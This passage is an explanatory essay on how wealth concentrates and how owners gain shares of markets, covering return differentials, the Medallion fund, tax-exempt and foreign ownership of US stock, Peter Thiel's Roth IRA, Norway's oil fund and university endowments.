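When returns are volatile, luck also concentrates wealth. Biondi and Olla (2018), in *Financial accumulation implies ever-increasing wealth inequality*, proved that if a fixed group of investors reinvest everything and draw their returns from the same distribution, eventually one investor will hold nearly all the wealth most of the time, though which one may change. The proof requires their returns to differ from one another, and it leaves out taxes, spending and new investors. If the investors withdraw their profits each year instead, their shares stay close to where they began. Since luck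 can produce a very large fortune, having one is weak evidence that an investor will keep earning more.

### Which investors take over a market

In *Evolution and Market Behavior* (1992), Lawrence Blume and David Easley tested whether markets steadily move wealth towards people with accurate beliefs, as many economists once expected. Investors in their model repeatedly bet on uncertain events. If everyone saves the same fraction of their wealth, the investor whose bets are closest to the Kelly rule, which here means dividing one's money between the possible outcomes in proportion to their true probabilities, ends up with everything. An investor who knows the probabilities but is too cautious to bet on them fully can lose out to a less well-informed investor whose bets happen to be closer to the rule.

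In *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (2006), Blume and Easley let investors choose how much to save. They assumed that people can insure against every possible event and that the economy's total output stays within fixed bounds. Attitudes to risk then have no effect on who survives in the long run. What counts is an index of patience and accuracy,

$$\ln\beta-\sum_k p_k\ln\frac{p_k}{q_k},$$

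where $\beta$ is the weight an investor gives to next year's consumption relative to this year's, $p_k$ is the true probability of outcome $k$, and $q_k$ is the probability the investor believes. The sum is zero for someone with correct beliefs and grows as beliefs move away from the truth. The investor with the highest index survives, and the shares of those with lower ones shrink towards zero.

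Suppose that each year has a 60% chance of being a good one for the economy, and an investor thinks the chance is 50%. If this investor and an equally patient, well-informed one both follow the Kelly rule given their own beliefs, the misinformed investor's wealth grows more slowly by $0.6\ln(0.6/0.5)+0.4\ln(0.4/0.5)$, or about two percentage points a year. The misinformed investor can close this gap by spending two percentage points less of its wealth each year.

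The result fails when people can't insure against everything. For example, an investor who is too optimistic about an asset may save more to buy it, and so outgrow someone who judged it correctly. In an economy that grows without limit, attitudes to risk again affect whose wealth grows fastest. *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* shows how this can let persistently wrong investors dominate the market.

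### Trading gains come from other traders

An investor who beats the market by trading existing shares does so at other investors' expense, because all investors together earn the market return. Suppose an owner holds a share $s$ of the market and beats its return $m$ by $a$, while everyone else trails it by $x$. The weighted average of their returns must equal $m$:

$$s(m+a)+(1-s)(m-x)=m,\qquad\text{so}\qquad x=\frac{as}{1-s}.$$

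If the owner beats the market by five percentage points, other investors trail it by only 0.05 points when the owner's share is 1%, which they would hardly notice. They trail by 0.56 points when the owner's share is 10%, and by five points when it is 50%.

The gap between the owner and everyone else is $a+x$, or $a/(1-s)$, so it widens as the owner grows. If $a$ stayed at five points, the owner would go from 1% of the market to half in about 78 years, compared with 92 years with a constant five-point difference in growth rates. But other investors would have to accept ever larger losses for this to happen.

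The losses also fall on fewer people than the formula implies. As William Sharpe pointed out in *The Arithmetic of Active Management* (1991), investors who hold the whole market earn the market return before costs, whatever the traders do. If they own half the market and the successful trader owns 10%, the trader's five-point lead over the market comes from the remaining 40%, who trail it by 1.25 points. Some of these losing investors will switch to index funds, leaving the trader with fewer people to profit from.

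Households have often earned less than the market. In the Norwegian data, their listed shares returned 5.4 percentage points a year more than safe government debt between 2005 and 2015, while the market as a whole returned 11.2 points more. Fagereng and colleagues explain that households bought near the peak and sold near the bottom in 2008 and 2009.

### Capacity limits and the Medallion fund

A trader usually runs out of good trades long before owning 10% of the market. Buying a lot of an underpriced share raises its price, and selling a lot lowers it, so each extra dollar in a strategy earns less than the one before, until the strategy reaches its capacity limit.

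Jonathan Berk and Richard Green modeled this effect in investment funds in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets* (2004). Suppose a manager's strategy beats the market by five percentage points on a very small sum, and the average excess return falls by one point for each $1 billion in the fund. If the fund charges 1%, investors keep adding money until it reaches $4 billion. At that size, the strategy beats the market by only enough to cover the fee, so investors earn the market return. The manager is still skilled and collects $40 million a year. This explains why past performance can attract money without predicting future performance, even when some managers are much better than others.

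An owner investing its own money would stop adding to the same strategy sooner. Total profit above the market return peaks at $62.5 million a year, when the owner has put in $2.5 billion, so the rest of its wealth is better held in an index fund. Since that extra profit stays the same as the fortune grows further, it adds 2.5 percentage points a year to the return on a $2.5 billion fortune, about 0.6 points on $10 billion and 0.06 points on $100 billion.

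The most extreme real example is the Medallion fund, run by Renaissance Technologies, the hedge fund firm of the mathematician Jim Simons. Medallion uses computer models to make large numbers of short-term trades. In *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019), Gregory Zuckerman puts its average return from 1988 to 2018 at 66% a year before fees and 39% after them, and its total trading profits at over $100 billion. At 39% a year, $10 billion would grow in 28 years to more than $100 trillion, roughly the value of all the world's listed companies.

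Nothing like that happened, because Renaissance limited Medallion's size. It stopped taking new outside money in 1993, later returned what outsiders still had in the fund, and ran it almost entirely for its own employees. It kept the fund to about $10 billion by paying out profits instead of reinvesting them, so in the growth equation the payouts offset the very high returns.

The employees became very rich, but they had to invest their payouts somewhere else. Suppose they had $100 billion in total, with $10 billion in Medallion earning 39% and the rest earning 7%. Their wealth would earn 10.2%, a lead of 3.2 points over an ordinary investor. If they had $1 trillion, with the same $10 billion in Medallion, the lead would be only 0.3 points. Renaissance also runs funds for outsiders, which hold shares for longer and can take much more money. Their returns have been far lower than Medallion's,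 and the largest lost about a fifth of its value in 2020, while Medallion gained 76%.

### Returns from building new assets

A company that builds a profitable factory or develops a new drug adds to total wealth. Its owner's wealth can grow five percentage points a year faster than everyone else's without lowering anyone's return, even if the owner already holds half of all wealth. Some of the gain may come from others, since a successful new company often takes customers from existing ones. But this kind of growth doesn't depend on other traders losing money, so it is a more plausible way than trading to gain a very large share of wealth.

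New companies seem to produce the fastest-growing fortunes. Hubmer and colleagues split Norway's richest 0.1% by how much wealth they had started with or inherited. Among those aged 50 to 54, the quarter with the least had earned 12.2% a year on their net wealth over the previous 26 years, while the quarter with the most had earned 7.5%. Nearly all of the difference came from their businesses and shares, which returned 18% for the first group and 8.5% for the second. The first group's returns overstate what founders typically earn, because people whose companies failed never reached the top 0.1%.

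*Private Innovation and Wealth Inequality* finds that private companies' share of the value of American innovation rose sharply from the mid-1980s and settled at around 35% to 40% between 1995 and 2015. The share rose because each of their patents became more valuable, not because they had more patents. Wealthy people own most of these companies, so they received most of the gains.

A business's rate of return can fall as it grows. It may run short of customers, good managers or credit, and its next factory is usually less profitable than its first. In the Norwegian data, the return on businesses and shares is above 16% for households in much of the richest tenth but only 11% for the top 0.1%. Hubmer and colleagues could reproduce the histories of both new and old fortunes only with a model in which an entrepreneur's rate of return falls as the business grows. An owner can avoid this by starting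 or buying other businesses, but each one has to earn enough to keep the owner's average return from falling.

### How slowly wealth distributions move

Even a lasting change in returns takes a long time to work through the distribution of wealth. In *The Dynamics of Inequality* (2016), Xavier Gabaix and three colleagues analysed models in which fortunes grow at random rates and large ones tend to fall back towards the average. Leaving out deaths, the distribution approaches its new long-run shape at a rate of about

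$$\lambda=\frac{h^2}{2\sigma^2},$$

where $h$ is the yearly rate at which a typical large fortune falls behind average wealth and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of its growth. If $h$ is 3% and $\sigma$ is 20%, then $\lambda$ is about 1.1% a year, and it takes some 62 years to cover half the distance.

American wealth inequality has risen much faster since 1980 than such models predict. Gabaix and colleagues could match the speed only by adding persistent differences between investors, along with returns that rise with wealth. This is indirect evidence for such advantages, because higher saving by the rich would also make inequality rise faster. Blanchet decomposed American wealth since 1962 and found that saving played the larger role.

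Over a few years, differences in returns can account for most of the change in how wealth is distributed. The top 1%'s share of Swedish wealth rose by 0.32 percentage points a year between 2000 and 2007. Bach and colleagues gave each household its actual return and assumed that all households added new savings at the same rate relative to their wealth. This predicted a rise of 0.41 points a year and matched the yearly ups and downs almost exactly. Since the rich own most stocks, their share of total wealth rises and falls with stock prices, so a good decade for the stock market can be mistaken for a lasting advantage for the rich.

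The distribution of wealth may also have no stable shape. *Who is in equilibrium?* (Astuti, 2024) used Italian household surveys from 2000 to 2020 and lists of Italian billionaires to estimate how large fortunes change. The richest spent so little of their wealth, and their returns varied so much, that inequality would keep rising if nothing else changed. Even with parameters that did lead to a stable distribution, wealth took far longer to reach it than the usual time between economic shocks.

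## Have untaxed accounts displaced taxed owners of American shares?

In 1965 American investors held 79% of the country's corporate stock in taxable accounts. By 2022 they held 27% that way, according to Rosenthal and Mucciolo, and foreign investors and retirement accounts held most of the rest. Most of this shift came from new money and new kinds of account. The share formula predicts a drift in the same direction when some owners pay tax and others don't, but the shift happened far too fast for tax drag to explain.

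### Sorting shareholders by tax treatment

The data come from the Federal Reserve's *Financial Accounts of the United States*, which estimates each quarter who holds corporate shares but doesn't separate taxed owners from untaxed ones. The largest holder is the "household sector", whose holdings are mostly what remains after the Federal Reserve subtracts everyone else's. This sector combines ordinary brokerage accounts with charities' shares and individual retirement accounts (IRAs).

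Rosenthal and Mucciolo regrouped the holdings by tax treatment. To avoid double counting, they removed the shares that companies own in one another and assigned the $17 trillion of shares inside mutual funds and similar funds to the funds' investors. They also took out foreign companies' shares and added foreign direct investment, meaning stakes of 10% or more in American companies. Most direct investment is in majority-owned subsidiaries, such as the American business of the German company Siemens.

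Some of these steps rest on assumptions. For example, the Federal Reserve doesn't report who owns exchange-traded funds, so Rosenthal and Mucciolo assumed that their owners resemble those of mutual funds. They also count foreigners as untaxed, which is only roughly true. Better data might change the 27% by a few points, but would hardly bring it back near 79%.

The measure also leaves out S corporations, mostly private companies whose owners, nearly all of them taxable Americans, pay the tax on the profits themselves. The Federal Reserve valued S corporations at $9.5 trillion at the end of 2025, compared with roughly $86 trillion for the stock that Rosenthal and Mucciolo's method covers. If taxable accounts still held 27% of that stock, including S corporations would raise the taxable share to about a third. Business profits have moved from ordinary corporations to S corporations and partnerships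 over the decades, so some taxed owners have dropped out of the statistics without selling anything.

### A gap of four points a year

The table applies the implied-differential test to each group, treating its whole change in share as the result of a growth gap.

| Owner | Share at start | Share at end | Implied gap (points a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxable accounts, 1965–2022 | 79% | 27% | −4.1 |
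| All retirement accounts, 1965–2022 | 7% | 27% | +2.8 |
| Defined-benefit pension plans, 1965–1985 | about 5% | 22% | about +8 |
| Defined-benefit pension plans, 1985–2022 | 22% | 7% | −3.6 |
| Foreign investors, 1986–2022 | 16% | 42% | +3.7 |

At today's tax rates, a top-bracket household that holds its shares for 30 years loses about one point a year to tax. A one-point gap from 1965 to 2022 would have lowered the taxable share from 79% to 68%. The loss was larger in the past. In 1965 the top rate on dividends was 70%, so someone paying that rate on a 3% dividend yield lost 2.1 points a year on dividends alone. But even if every taxable investor had trailed untaxed investors by two points a year for the whole period, taxable accounts would have held 55% of the stock in 2022.

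The timing doesn't fit either. Tax drag lowers growth every year, but the taxable share stopped falling in 2008 and then rose slowly as the stock market recovered.

Retirement accounts seem to have reached their current share of American stock by the mid-1980s. Defined-benefit plans held 22% in 1985, and defined-contribution plans have held around 7% for the last four decades. Together they held close to 30% in 1985, slightly more than all retirement accounts held in 2022. Foreigners have increased their share the most since the mid-1980s.

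### Why pension plans gained share and then lost it

A defined-benefit plan promises each worker a pension based on pay and years of service. The employer pays into a tax-exempt fund. These plans spread during the Second World War, when the government controlled wages and employers competed for workers by offering pensions instead of higher pay.

A young pension plan has many contributors and few pensioners, so it buys shares. Private defined-benefit plans bought more shares than they sold in every year from 1952 to 1983, according to the Federal Reserve. Most private employers later turned away from these plans because of their long-term cost. Contributions then shrank while existing workers retired and drew their pensions.

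Suppose an old plan earns 7% a year untaxed, receives contributions worth 2% of its assets and pays out 8%. Its assets grow by only 1% a year. If a taxed household earns the same return, loses one percentage point to tax and spends 2% of its wealth, its wealth grows by 4% a year.

Private plans have sold more shares than they bought in every year since 2011. Their net sales from 2011 to 2025 came to $1.7 trillion, more than they still own. The Federal Reserve estimates that they held $1.20 trillion of shares at the start of 2025 and $1.21 trillion at the end, although the American market rose 15.6% that year. They sold $163 billion of shares during the year, which offset nearly all of the price gain. They added only about $20 billion to their bonds and other debt securities, according to the same data, so most of the proceeds probably left the plans to pay for pensions.

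Good returns also add less to a pension fund than to a family's portfolio. The employer has promised fixed pensions, so it can contribute less when the investments do well, and the excess return goes to the employer instead of compounding in the fund.

### New accounts and rollovers

Congress created IRAs in 1974 and opened them to all workers in 1981. By 2022, IRAs held 11% of American stock. The implied-differential test doesn't work for IRAs because their share started at zero, and no finite growth rate could raise it from there.

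Most of the growth in IRAs came from rollovers, in which workers who retire or change jobs move their savings from an employer's plan to an IRA. A $300,000 rollover raises the IRA share and lowers the workplace share, but the owner and the tax treatment stay the same. Rollovers also help explain why defined-contribution plans, in which each worker has a personal account, have kept roughly the same share for decades despite tax exemption and steady contributions.

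Retirement accounts as a whole needed a lead of 2.8 points a year to go from 7% to 27%. If the tax exemption accounted for one point, net contributions worth about 2% of assets a year would have accounted for the rest. The exemption may have encouraged those contributions, since people save in these accounts partly to avoid tax. But we can't tell from the balances alone how much of the money people would have saved in taxable accounts anyway.

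### Did tax treatment draw in foreign capital?

Rosenthal and Mucciolo attribute the growth in foreign ownership largely to America's favourable tax treatment of foreign investors. Compounding of that tax advantage could not have produced the growth on its own. Foreign private investors have an advantage over a taxed American household of at most about 0.8 percentage points a year, before tax in their home countries. Over 36 years, that would have raised their share from 16% to about 20%.

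Low taxes could instead have persuaded foreigners to send more money. The ownership totals can't confirm this, because over the same decades capital markets became more international and foreign countries cut their own corporate tax rates, partly to attract investment. For most of the last 60 years, Americans' holdings of foreign companies also grew about as fast as foreigners' holdings of American ones. Americans generally get no exemption from US tax by buying foreign shares, so much of the growth in both directions may reflect investors spreading their money across more countries. A better test would compare investors from countries whose tax treaties changed with investors from countries whose treaties didn't.

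Foreigners have also gained on American owners whom the United States taxes more lightly than it taxes them. Foreigners held 31% of American shares in 2007 and 42% in 2022, while the portion in taxable American accounts was roughly flat from 2008. So most of what foreigners gained after 2008 must have come from retirement accounts and other exempt American owners.

Rising share prices explain most of the recent growth in the dollar value of foreign holdings. Holdings outside direct investment rose by $9.6 trillion between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025, and the Federal Reserve records $7.8 trillion of that as price gains. The rest came to about $0.6 trillion a year, or around 4% of what foreigners already held. New money at that rate could by itself account for a gap like the one in the table. Direct investment depended even more on prices, gaining about $8 trillion in value over the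 same three years with less than $0.9 trillion of new investment.

### Since 2022

The foreign share has barely changed. At the end of 2025 foreigners held $19.9 trillion of American shares and $18.4 trillion of direct investment. Rosenthal and Mucciolo estimate that Americans indirectly own about 17% of direct investment through shares in the foreign parent companies. Excluding that portion, foreigners own about 41% of American stock.

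The U.S. Treasury's figure for 2025 is much lower, at 18%. That figure leaves out direct investment, and the Treasury's total probably counts both funds and the shares inside them. Dividing foreigners' $19.9 trillion by the value of all shares in the Federal Reserve's accounts, including fund shares and the foreign shares that Americans own, also gives 18%.

The share held in taxable accounts is harder to update because the Federal Reserve doesn't separate these accounts from IRAs. The household sector's share of all equities in the Fed's data rose from 40% at the end of 2023 to 42% in mid-2026, while pension funds' direct holdings fell from 9.3% to 8.2%. These figures don't show that the taxable share has started falling again, but IRA growth could explain some of the household sector's gain.

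### Did the beneficial owners change?

Taxable and retirement accounts together held 86% of American stock in 1965 and 54% in 2022. Taxable accounts lost 52 percentage points, 20 of which went to retirement accounts, whose beneficial owners are also mostly American households. Someone who owns an index fund through a retirement account instead of a brokerage account owns the same companies and pays less tax.

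The taxed and untaxed owners may not be the same households, though. If a wealthy family sells shares and a factory workers' pension plan buys them, ownership has spread. The account totals don't identify their owners, so they can't show how often this happened. Rosenthal and Burke's *Who Owns US Stock?* reports that in 2019, with both kinds of account combined, shareholders in the richest tenth of households owned an average of $1.7 million of stock, and those in the poorer half owned about $11,000. Only 31% of households in the poorer half owned any.

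Government plans held about three quarters of all stock in defined-benefit plans in 2022. Rosenthal and Mucciolo note that one could treat taxpayers as the beneficial owners of this stock, because governments must pay the promised pensions no matter how the shares perform.

The shift to foreign ownership changed the beneficial owners of American companies, but it did not necessarily make Americans poorer. An American who sells shares in Apple to a Dutch investor and buys shares in a Dutch company is just as rich as before. At the end of 2025 Americans held $25.6 trillion of foreign equity, including direct investment, while foreigners held $38.3 trillion of American equity.

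### Peter Thiel's retirement account

One retirement account grew far larger. *Lord of the Roths*, published in 2021 by the news organisation ProPublica, used confidential tax records to trace the Roth IRA of Peter Thiel, a founder of the payments company PayPal. In January 1999 Thiel paid $1,700 for 1.7 million PayPal shares, a tenth of a cent each, and held them in the account. The custodian valued the account at $1,664 at the end of that year, and Thiel never paid in again. It held $28.5 million by the end of 2002, after eBay bought PayPal. Thiel then used it to invest in other young companies, including Facebook, and by the end of 2019 it held $5 billion.

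That is an average growth rate of about 111% a year for 20 years. ProPublica calculates that Thiel would have paid 29% of the PayPal gain in federal and Californian tax if he had held the shares in an ordinary account. If he had paid 29% of the whole account in 2002 and again in 2019, he would still have had about $2.5 billion. If he had paid 29% of every year's gain, which the law doesn't require, he would have had roughly $650 million. The exemption therefore made his final balance between two and eight times as large. At 7% a year, the same account would have reached only about $6,400, so his higher return made the balance nearly 800,000 times as large.

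Some of that return was an inflow. PayPal later disclosed that it had sold the founders' shares below their fair value, and within about a month of Thiel's purchase other investors paid $500,000 for a stake in the company. Buying an asset for less than it is worth adds value to the account, which gets around the limit on contributions, then $2,000 a year. Investors aren't allowed to do this. The founder of the firm that held the account called the purchase "very legitimate", and an IRS audit of Thiel that began in 2011 ended with no extra tax due. The records don't show whether the auditors examined the Roth.

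Accounts like this are too rare to explain the shift in American share ownership. Congressional investigators estimated that about 300 taxpayers had IRAs worth more than $25 million in 2011, and the average Roth held $39,108 in 2018. All IRAs together held $19.2 trillion at the end of 2025, so even $5 billion would be less than 0.03% of the total.

The exemption will matter more to Thiel's share of wealth if his returns become ordinary. ProPublica calculates that at 6% a year, with no withdrawals, the account would reach $263 billion by 2087, when Thiel would turn 120. If everyone else's wealth grew at 5%, most of that growth would only keep pace with theirs, and his share of the total would not quite double over the 68 years to 2087.

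## How did sovereign wealth funds gain their share of the world's companies?

Peter Thiel's retirement account grew almost entirely through its own returns. Norway's Government Pension Fund Global, which invests the state's oil and gas revenue abroad, gained its share of the world's listed companies mostly from oil money, and partly from decisions to hold more stocks and fewer bonds. That share averaged 1.5%. Norges Bank Investment Management (2026), the arm of Norway's central bank that runs the fund, valued it at 21,268 billion kroner at the end of 2025, or a little over 2 trillion US dollars. Investment returns made up 63% of that value but did very little to raise the fund's share of the world's listed companies.

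Norway's sovereign wealth fund holds about an eighth of the roughly 16 trillion dollars in sovereign wealth funds worldwide. The country's central bank manages it in the bank's own name, and the state is the beneficial owner.

### Where the 21 trillion kroner came from

From 1996 to the end of 2025, the government paid 6,191 billion kroner into the fund and took out 687 billion. The investments earned 13,457 billion, currency movements added 2,391 billion, and management fees cost 85 billion.

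The currency gain does not change how much of any company the fund owns. When the krone falls, foreign shares are worth more kroner. Between the end of 2024 and June 2026, the krone recovered and the accumulated currency gain shrank from 3,547 billion to 1,965 billion kroner, but this did not reduce the fund's stake in any company. NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026) put the fund at 22,014 billion kroner at the end of September, down 670 billion in three months. Investment losses accounted for only 278 billion of that fall, and a stronger krone probably explains most of the rest.

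The return figure is also misleading, because other shareholders earned the market return too. If the government put one krone of oil money into shares in 2000 and it has since grown to five, the accounts show one krone of inflow and four of return, but the investment is still roughly the same fraction of the market.

If the oil money had stopped at the end of 1998, when the fund was worth about $23 billion, we estimate that the fund would now own less than 0.1% of the world's listed companies, even with today's larger allocation to shares. At the returns the fund actually earned, and with no withdrawals, the $23 billion would have grown about five and a half times, to less than $130 billion, while the market it invests in grew roughly fivefold.

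### The ownership share since 1998

The fund bought its first shares in 1998. Norges Bank Investment Management's *Sammensetningen av Petroleumsfondets portefølje* values them at about $9 billion at the end of that year, in a market worth about $19 trillion. That total includes only the larger companies in 21 countries, so the fund's share of all listed companies was smaller than the table's 0.05%.

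| Date | Ownership share | Shares as part of the fund | New money since 1996, after withdrawals and fees (billion kroner) | Returns since 1996 (billion kroner) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 1998 | about 0.05% | 40% | – | – |
| End of 2014 | 1.3% | 61% | 3,425 | 2,343 |
| End of 2015 | 1.3% | 61% | 3,468 | 2,676 |
| Mid-2019 | 1.4% | 69% | – | – |
| End of 2020 | 1.5% | about 70% | 3,038 | 6,427 |
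| End of 2025 | 1.5% | 71% | 5,419 | 13,457 |
| Mid-2026 | 1.5% | 72% | 5,509 | 15,210 |

The mid-2019 figures come from IR Impact's *Equities attract more of Norway's trillion-dollar fund* (2019), and the mid-2026 ones from Norges Bank Investment Management's *Current market value*.

The fund gained most of its present share by 2014, when the government had still paid in more than the investments had earned. It has earned 83% of its total return since then, but its ownership share has risen by only 0.2 percentage points. The implied differential is about 21 points a year through 2014 and 1.3 points a year afterwards.

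In the early years, inflows were large relative to the fund. New cash enlarged the share portfolio by more than 50% a year from 2000 to 2002, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *Investing in equities*. In 2005, the government paid in 220 billion kroner, or 22% of the fund's value at the start of the year (Norges Bank Investment Management, 2006). In 2025, it paid in 327 billion kroner, or only 1.7%.

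The fund also benefited from when it bought shares. Its shares lost a total of 39% from 2000 to 2002 and another 41% in 2008, based on the yearly returns in Norges Bank Investment Management's *Government Pension Fund Global Annual Report 2015*. The 2008 loss came while the fund was raising its allocation to shares from 40% to 60% over two years. Other shareholders had losses too, but the fund was buying heavily while prices were low, so each krone of new money bought a larger fraction of the market.

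Between 2015 and 2020, Norway's government withdrew about 430 billion kroner more from its sovereign wealth fund than it put in, yet the fund's share of the world's listed companies rose from 1.3% to 1.5%. Norway was raising the proportion of the fund held in stocks from about 61% to about 70%, which by itself would have produced that increase. An owner can therefore gain a larger share of listed companies by selling bonds to buy stocks, without its share of all wealth changing.

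The opposite happened over the next five years, when the government added almost 2,400 billion kroner and the ownership share hardly moved. The fund's shares returned about 75% over this period, while its bonds lost about 2%. Norway's finance ministry requires the fund to return to 70% shares when the mix drifts too far, so much of the new money had to go into bonds. Norges Bank Investment Management's *The investments* shows that in 2025 the fund bought 552 billion kroner more bonds than it sold, and sold 19 billion kroner more shares than it bought.

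The fund also holds a smaller fraction of American companies than of European ones. Its average stake therefore falls when American shares rise faster than others, as they did for much of this period.

The ownership share grew about 32-fold from 1998 to 2025. The larger allocation to stocks accounts for a factor of about 1.8. Almost all of the remaining factor of 18 came from new money and the returns on it.

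### How much did beating the market add?

The fund beat its benchmark, a mix of global share and bond indexes, by an average of 0.24 percentage points a year from 1998 to 2025. Compounded over 28 years, investment skill would have made the fund about 7% larger than if it had simply held the benchmark ($e^{0.0024\times 28} \approx 1.07$).

The actual effect was smaller because much of the money arrived late and had less time to benefit. The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Statens pensjonsfond 2026* (2026) attributes about 97% of the fund's value to the money paid in and the return on the benchmark. Finance researchers Trond Døskeland and André Wattø Sjuve calculated for the ministry that active management had added just over 600 billion kroner by the end of 2024, or a little over 400 billion after costs. The excess return over the last 20 years averaged only 0.12 percentage points a year.

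The fund has done much better with the money it gives to outside firms, which pick shares in markets where local knowledge matters, such as smaller Asian companies. These firms have beaten the market by an average of 1.7 percentage points a year after costs since 1998. But they manage only 5% of the fund, so they raise its overall return by less than 0.1 points a year. Over 28 years they have added 93 billion kroner, less than half a percent of the fund's value. Their approach may be hard to extend to the other 95%, most of which is in large companies that many investors already study closely.

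The fund pays very little tax, partly because the United States exempts foreign states from tax on small shareholdings. Its tax expense in 2025 was 11 billion kroner, which reduced its return by about 0.05 percentage points. Even a tax advantage of one percentage point a year over every other shareholder, which is far too generous an estimate, would have made the fund only about 30% larger relative to them since 1998.

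### A fund without oil money

Norway has a second fund, the Government Pension Fund Norway, which the state-owned manager Folketrygdfondet invests at home and in other Nordic countries. Without large inflows, it has remained much smaller than the first fund, even though it has beaten its benchmark by 0.99 percentage points a year since 2007, about four times the larger fund's long-run average margin.

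Over 19 years, this advantage made the fund about 21% larger than if it had only matched its benchmark. But in December 2006 the fund had repaid 101.8 billion kroner to the state, roughly halving its capital, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Finance. At 0.99 points a year, the fund would need 70 years to make up for that payment.

The state still withdraws more from the fund than the fund gains by beating its benchmark. In 2025 the state took just under 12 billion kroner, about 3% of the fund's value at the start of the year. The fund beat its benchmark by 0.76 percentage points, which was worth about 3 billion kroner. In the first half of 2026 it trailed the benchmark by 0.19 percentage points, according to European Pensions' *Government Pension Fund Norway returns 7.4% in H1* (2026).

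The smaller fund grew from 212 billion kroner at the end of 2016 (Norwegian Ministry of Finance, 2017) to 417 billion at the end of 2025, or about 8% a year, compared with 12% for the global fund. The gap is due partly to oil money, but the global fund also gained from a weaker krone and held more shares in a strong decade for world markets.

Even a small fund can own a large share of a small market. According to its *Årsrapport 2019*, Folketrygdfondet held 5.3% of the Norwegian stock market, several times Norway's global fund's share of the world market.

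### What happens under the spending rule?

The Norwegian government pays all its net oil and gas revenue into the global fund, then takes money back to cover the deficit in the rest of its budget. The published inflow is the difference between the two. The 687 billion kroner of recorded withdrawals therefore covers only periods when the government took out more than it put in, and total spending from the fund has been much higher. In 2026 the fund is expected to pay for about 27% of government spending.

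Parliament supports a rule that the government should spend, on average, no more than the fund's expected return after inflation. The ministry puts this return at 3% of the fund a year, down from 4% under an earlier version of the rule. It wants spending in a normal year to be well below 3% so that the government can spend more in a recession or after a market crash.

This rule is meant to preserve the fund's purchasing power, not its ownership share. Suppose the oil money stops, the fund earns 3% a year after inflation, and the government spends that entire return. The fund then stays the same size in real terms. If the total value of the world's listed companies grows by 2% a year after inflation, the fund's share of them will halve in about 35 years.

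The fund has done better than the ministry expects, earning 4.3% a year after inflation and costs since 1998. If these returns continued and the government spent 3% a year, the fund would grow by 1.3% a year in real terms, and its share would take about a century to halve. The government would have to spend less than 3% for the fund to keep its share without new money.

If the fund had spent 3% from the start and received no further oil money, the $23 billion from 1998 would have grown to less than $60 billion by 2025. Its ownership share would be about 0.04%, slightly lower than when it began buying shares.

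### The 10% cap

The global fund may hold at most 10% of the voting shares in any listed company, except real estate companies. The cap prevents the fund from controlling the companies it invests in and keeps its stakes far below 50%, the level at which it could lose its American tax exemption on income from a company.

So far it affects few holdings. At the end of 2025 the fund owned more than 5% of only 68 companies, out of about 7,200. Outside real estate, its largest stake was 9.2% of the British chemicals company Croda. In real estate it owned 25.2% of Shaftesbury Capital, which owns property in central London.

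If the fund kept growing faster than the market, the cap would limit its purchases in Europe first. The fund's average stake in European companies was 2.3% at the end of 2015, compared with 1.3% worldwide. If that ratio held, the European average would reach 10% when the fund owned a little under 6% of the world's listed companies. It would then have to put further money into other regions, or into bonds and property.

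The cap also limits the fund to about a tenth of the listed market. Even if the fund's holdings grew two percentage points a year faster than everyone else's, reaching that limit would take about 100 years. That lead is much larger than the fund's excess return has ever provided over a long period.

Norway can change the limit, though. In 1998, when the fund owned less than 0.1% of the market, the finance ministry capped its stake in any company at 1%, as Norges Bank Investment Management reported at the time. Norway has since raised the cap to 10%. Under the original cap, the fund could not hold its current 1.5% of the market.

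## Have university endowments outgrown other owners?

A university endowment is donated money that a university invests to help pay for teaching, research and student aid. Like Norway's fund, it can last indefinitely and pays little tax, but it has no oil revenue, so more of its growth has to come from returns. The richest American endowments grew roughly three percentage points a year faster than household wealth between 1980 and 2016, but endowments as a whole have grown more slowly than household wealth since 2010.

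### Piketty's figures

In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2014), the economist Thomas Piketty used university endowments to test whether larger fortunes earn higher returns. Universities, unlike rich families, report their results every year. The table shows Piketty's average returns for 1980 to 2010, after inflation and management costs, as *Reading Capital... in the 21st Century (part 6 of x)* (2014) reproduces them.

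| Endowment | Average real return a year |
|---|---|
| Harvard, Yale and Princeton | 10.2% |
| Over $1 billion | 8.8% |
| $500 million to $1 billion | 7.8% |
| $100 million to $500 million | 7.1% |
| Under $100 million | 6.2% |

After 30 years, a four-point gap in annual returns makes a dollar invested at Harvard worth about three times a dollar invested at a small college, if both spend at the same rate.

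Piketty attributed the largest endowments' higher returns to economies of scale. Harvard spent nearly $100 million a year on managing about $30 billion, or 0.3%. A university that spends 0.5% of a $1 billion endowment has only $5 million, too little to hire specialists in private equity, hedge funds and other alternative investments. These made up over 60% of the largest endowments and about 10% of the smallest. Piketty doubted that risk was the main reason for the gap, because the largest endowments' returns didn't vary much more from year to year than those of small ones.

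Harvard, Yale and Princeton already had the three largest endowments in 1980, so Piketty didn't choose them for their later success. But the other classes seem to group universities by endowment size near the end of the period. That would exaggerate the effect of size on returns, since good returns help make an endowment large.

The richest university endowments grew roughly twice as fast as American household wealth from 1980 to 2016. According to Good Authority's *Elite private universities got much wealthier while most schools fell behind* (2021), the average endowment in the top 1% grew from $2 billion to $20 billion over that period, after inflation, or about 6.5% a year including gifts.

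### Skill or risk?

Risk probably matters more than Piketty thought. Chen (2016), in *Do The Rich Know Better?*, used data on 500 to 1,000 universities a year from 2000 to 2013 and also found that larger endowments earned much more. But when Chen compared their Sharpe ratios (return above the safe rate divided by volatility), large endowments did no better than small ones, and possibly worse. Their true ratios may be lower than measured, because they hold more private assets, which are appraised only occasionally and so appear less volatile than they are.

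Two later studies used the tax filings of American nonprofits, which include museums, hospitals and charities as well as private universities. Dahiya and Yermack (2018), in *Investment Returns and Distribution Policies of Non-Profit Endowment Funds*, followed 35,755 organisations from 2009 to 2018. On average, their endowments trailed a mix of 60% American shares and 40% Treasury bonds by 4.20 percentage points a year. They trailed a mix of index funds with similar risks, covering American shares, foreign shares, bonds and hedge funds, by only 0.39 points, so most of the 4.20 points came from the kinds of assets the endowments held. The largest endowments did worst by this second measure.

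Lo, Matveyev and Zeume (2025), in *The Risk, Reward, and Asset Allocation of Nonprofit Endowment Funds*, used the same tax filings for 2008 to 2020 and found the opposite, that larger endowments did better. Endowments trailed a cautious benchmark by about 20 percentage points over the whole period when each was counted equally, but beat it by 5 points, or less than half a point a year, when weighted by size.

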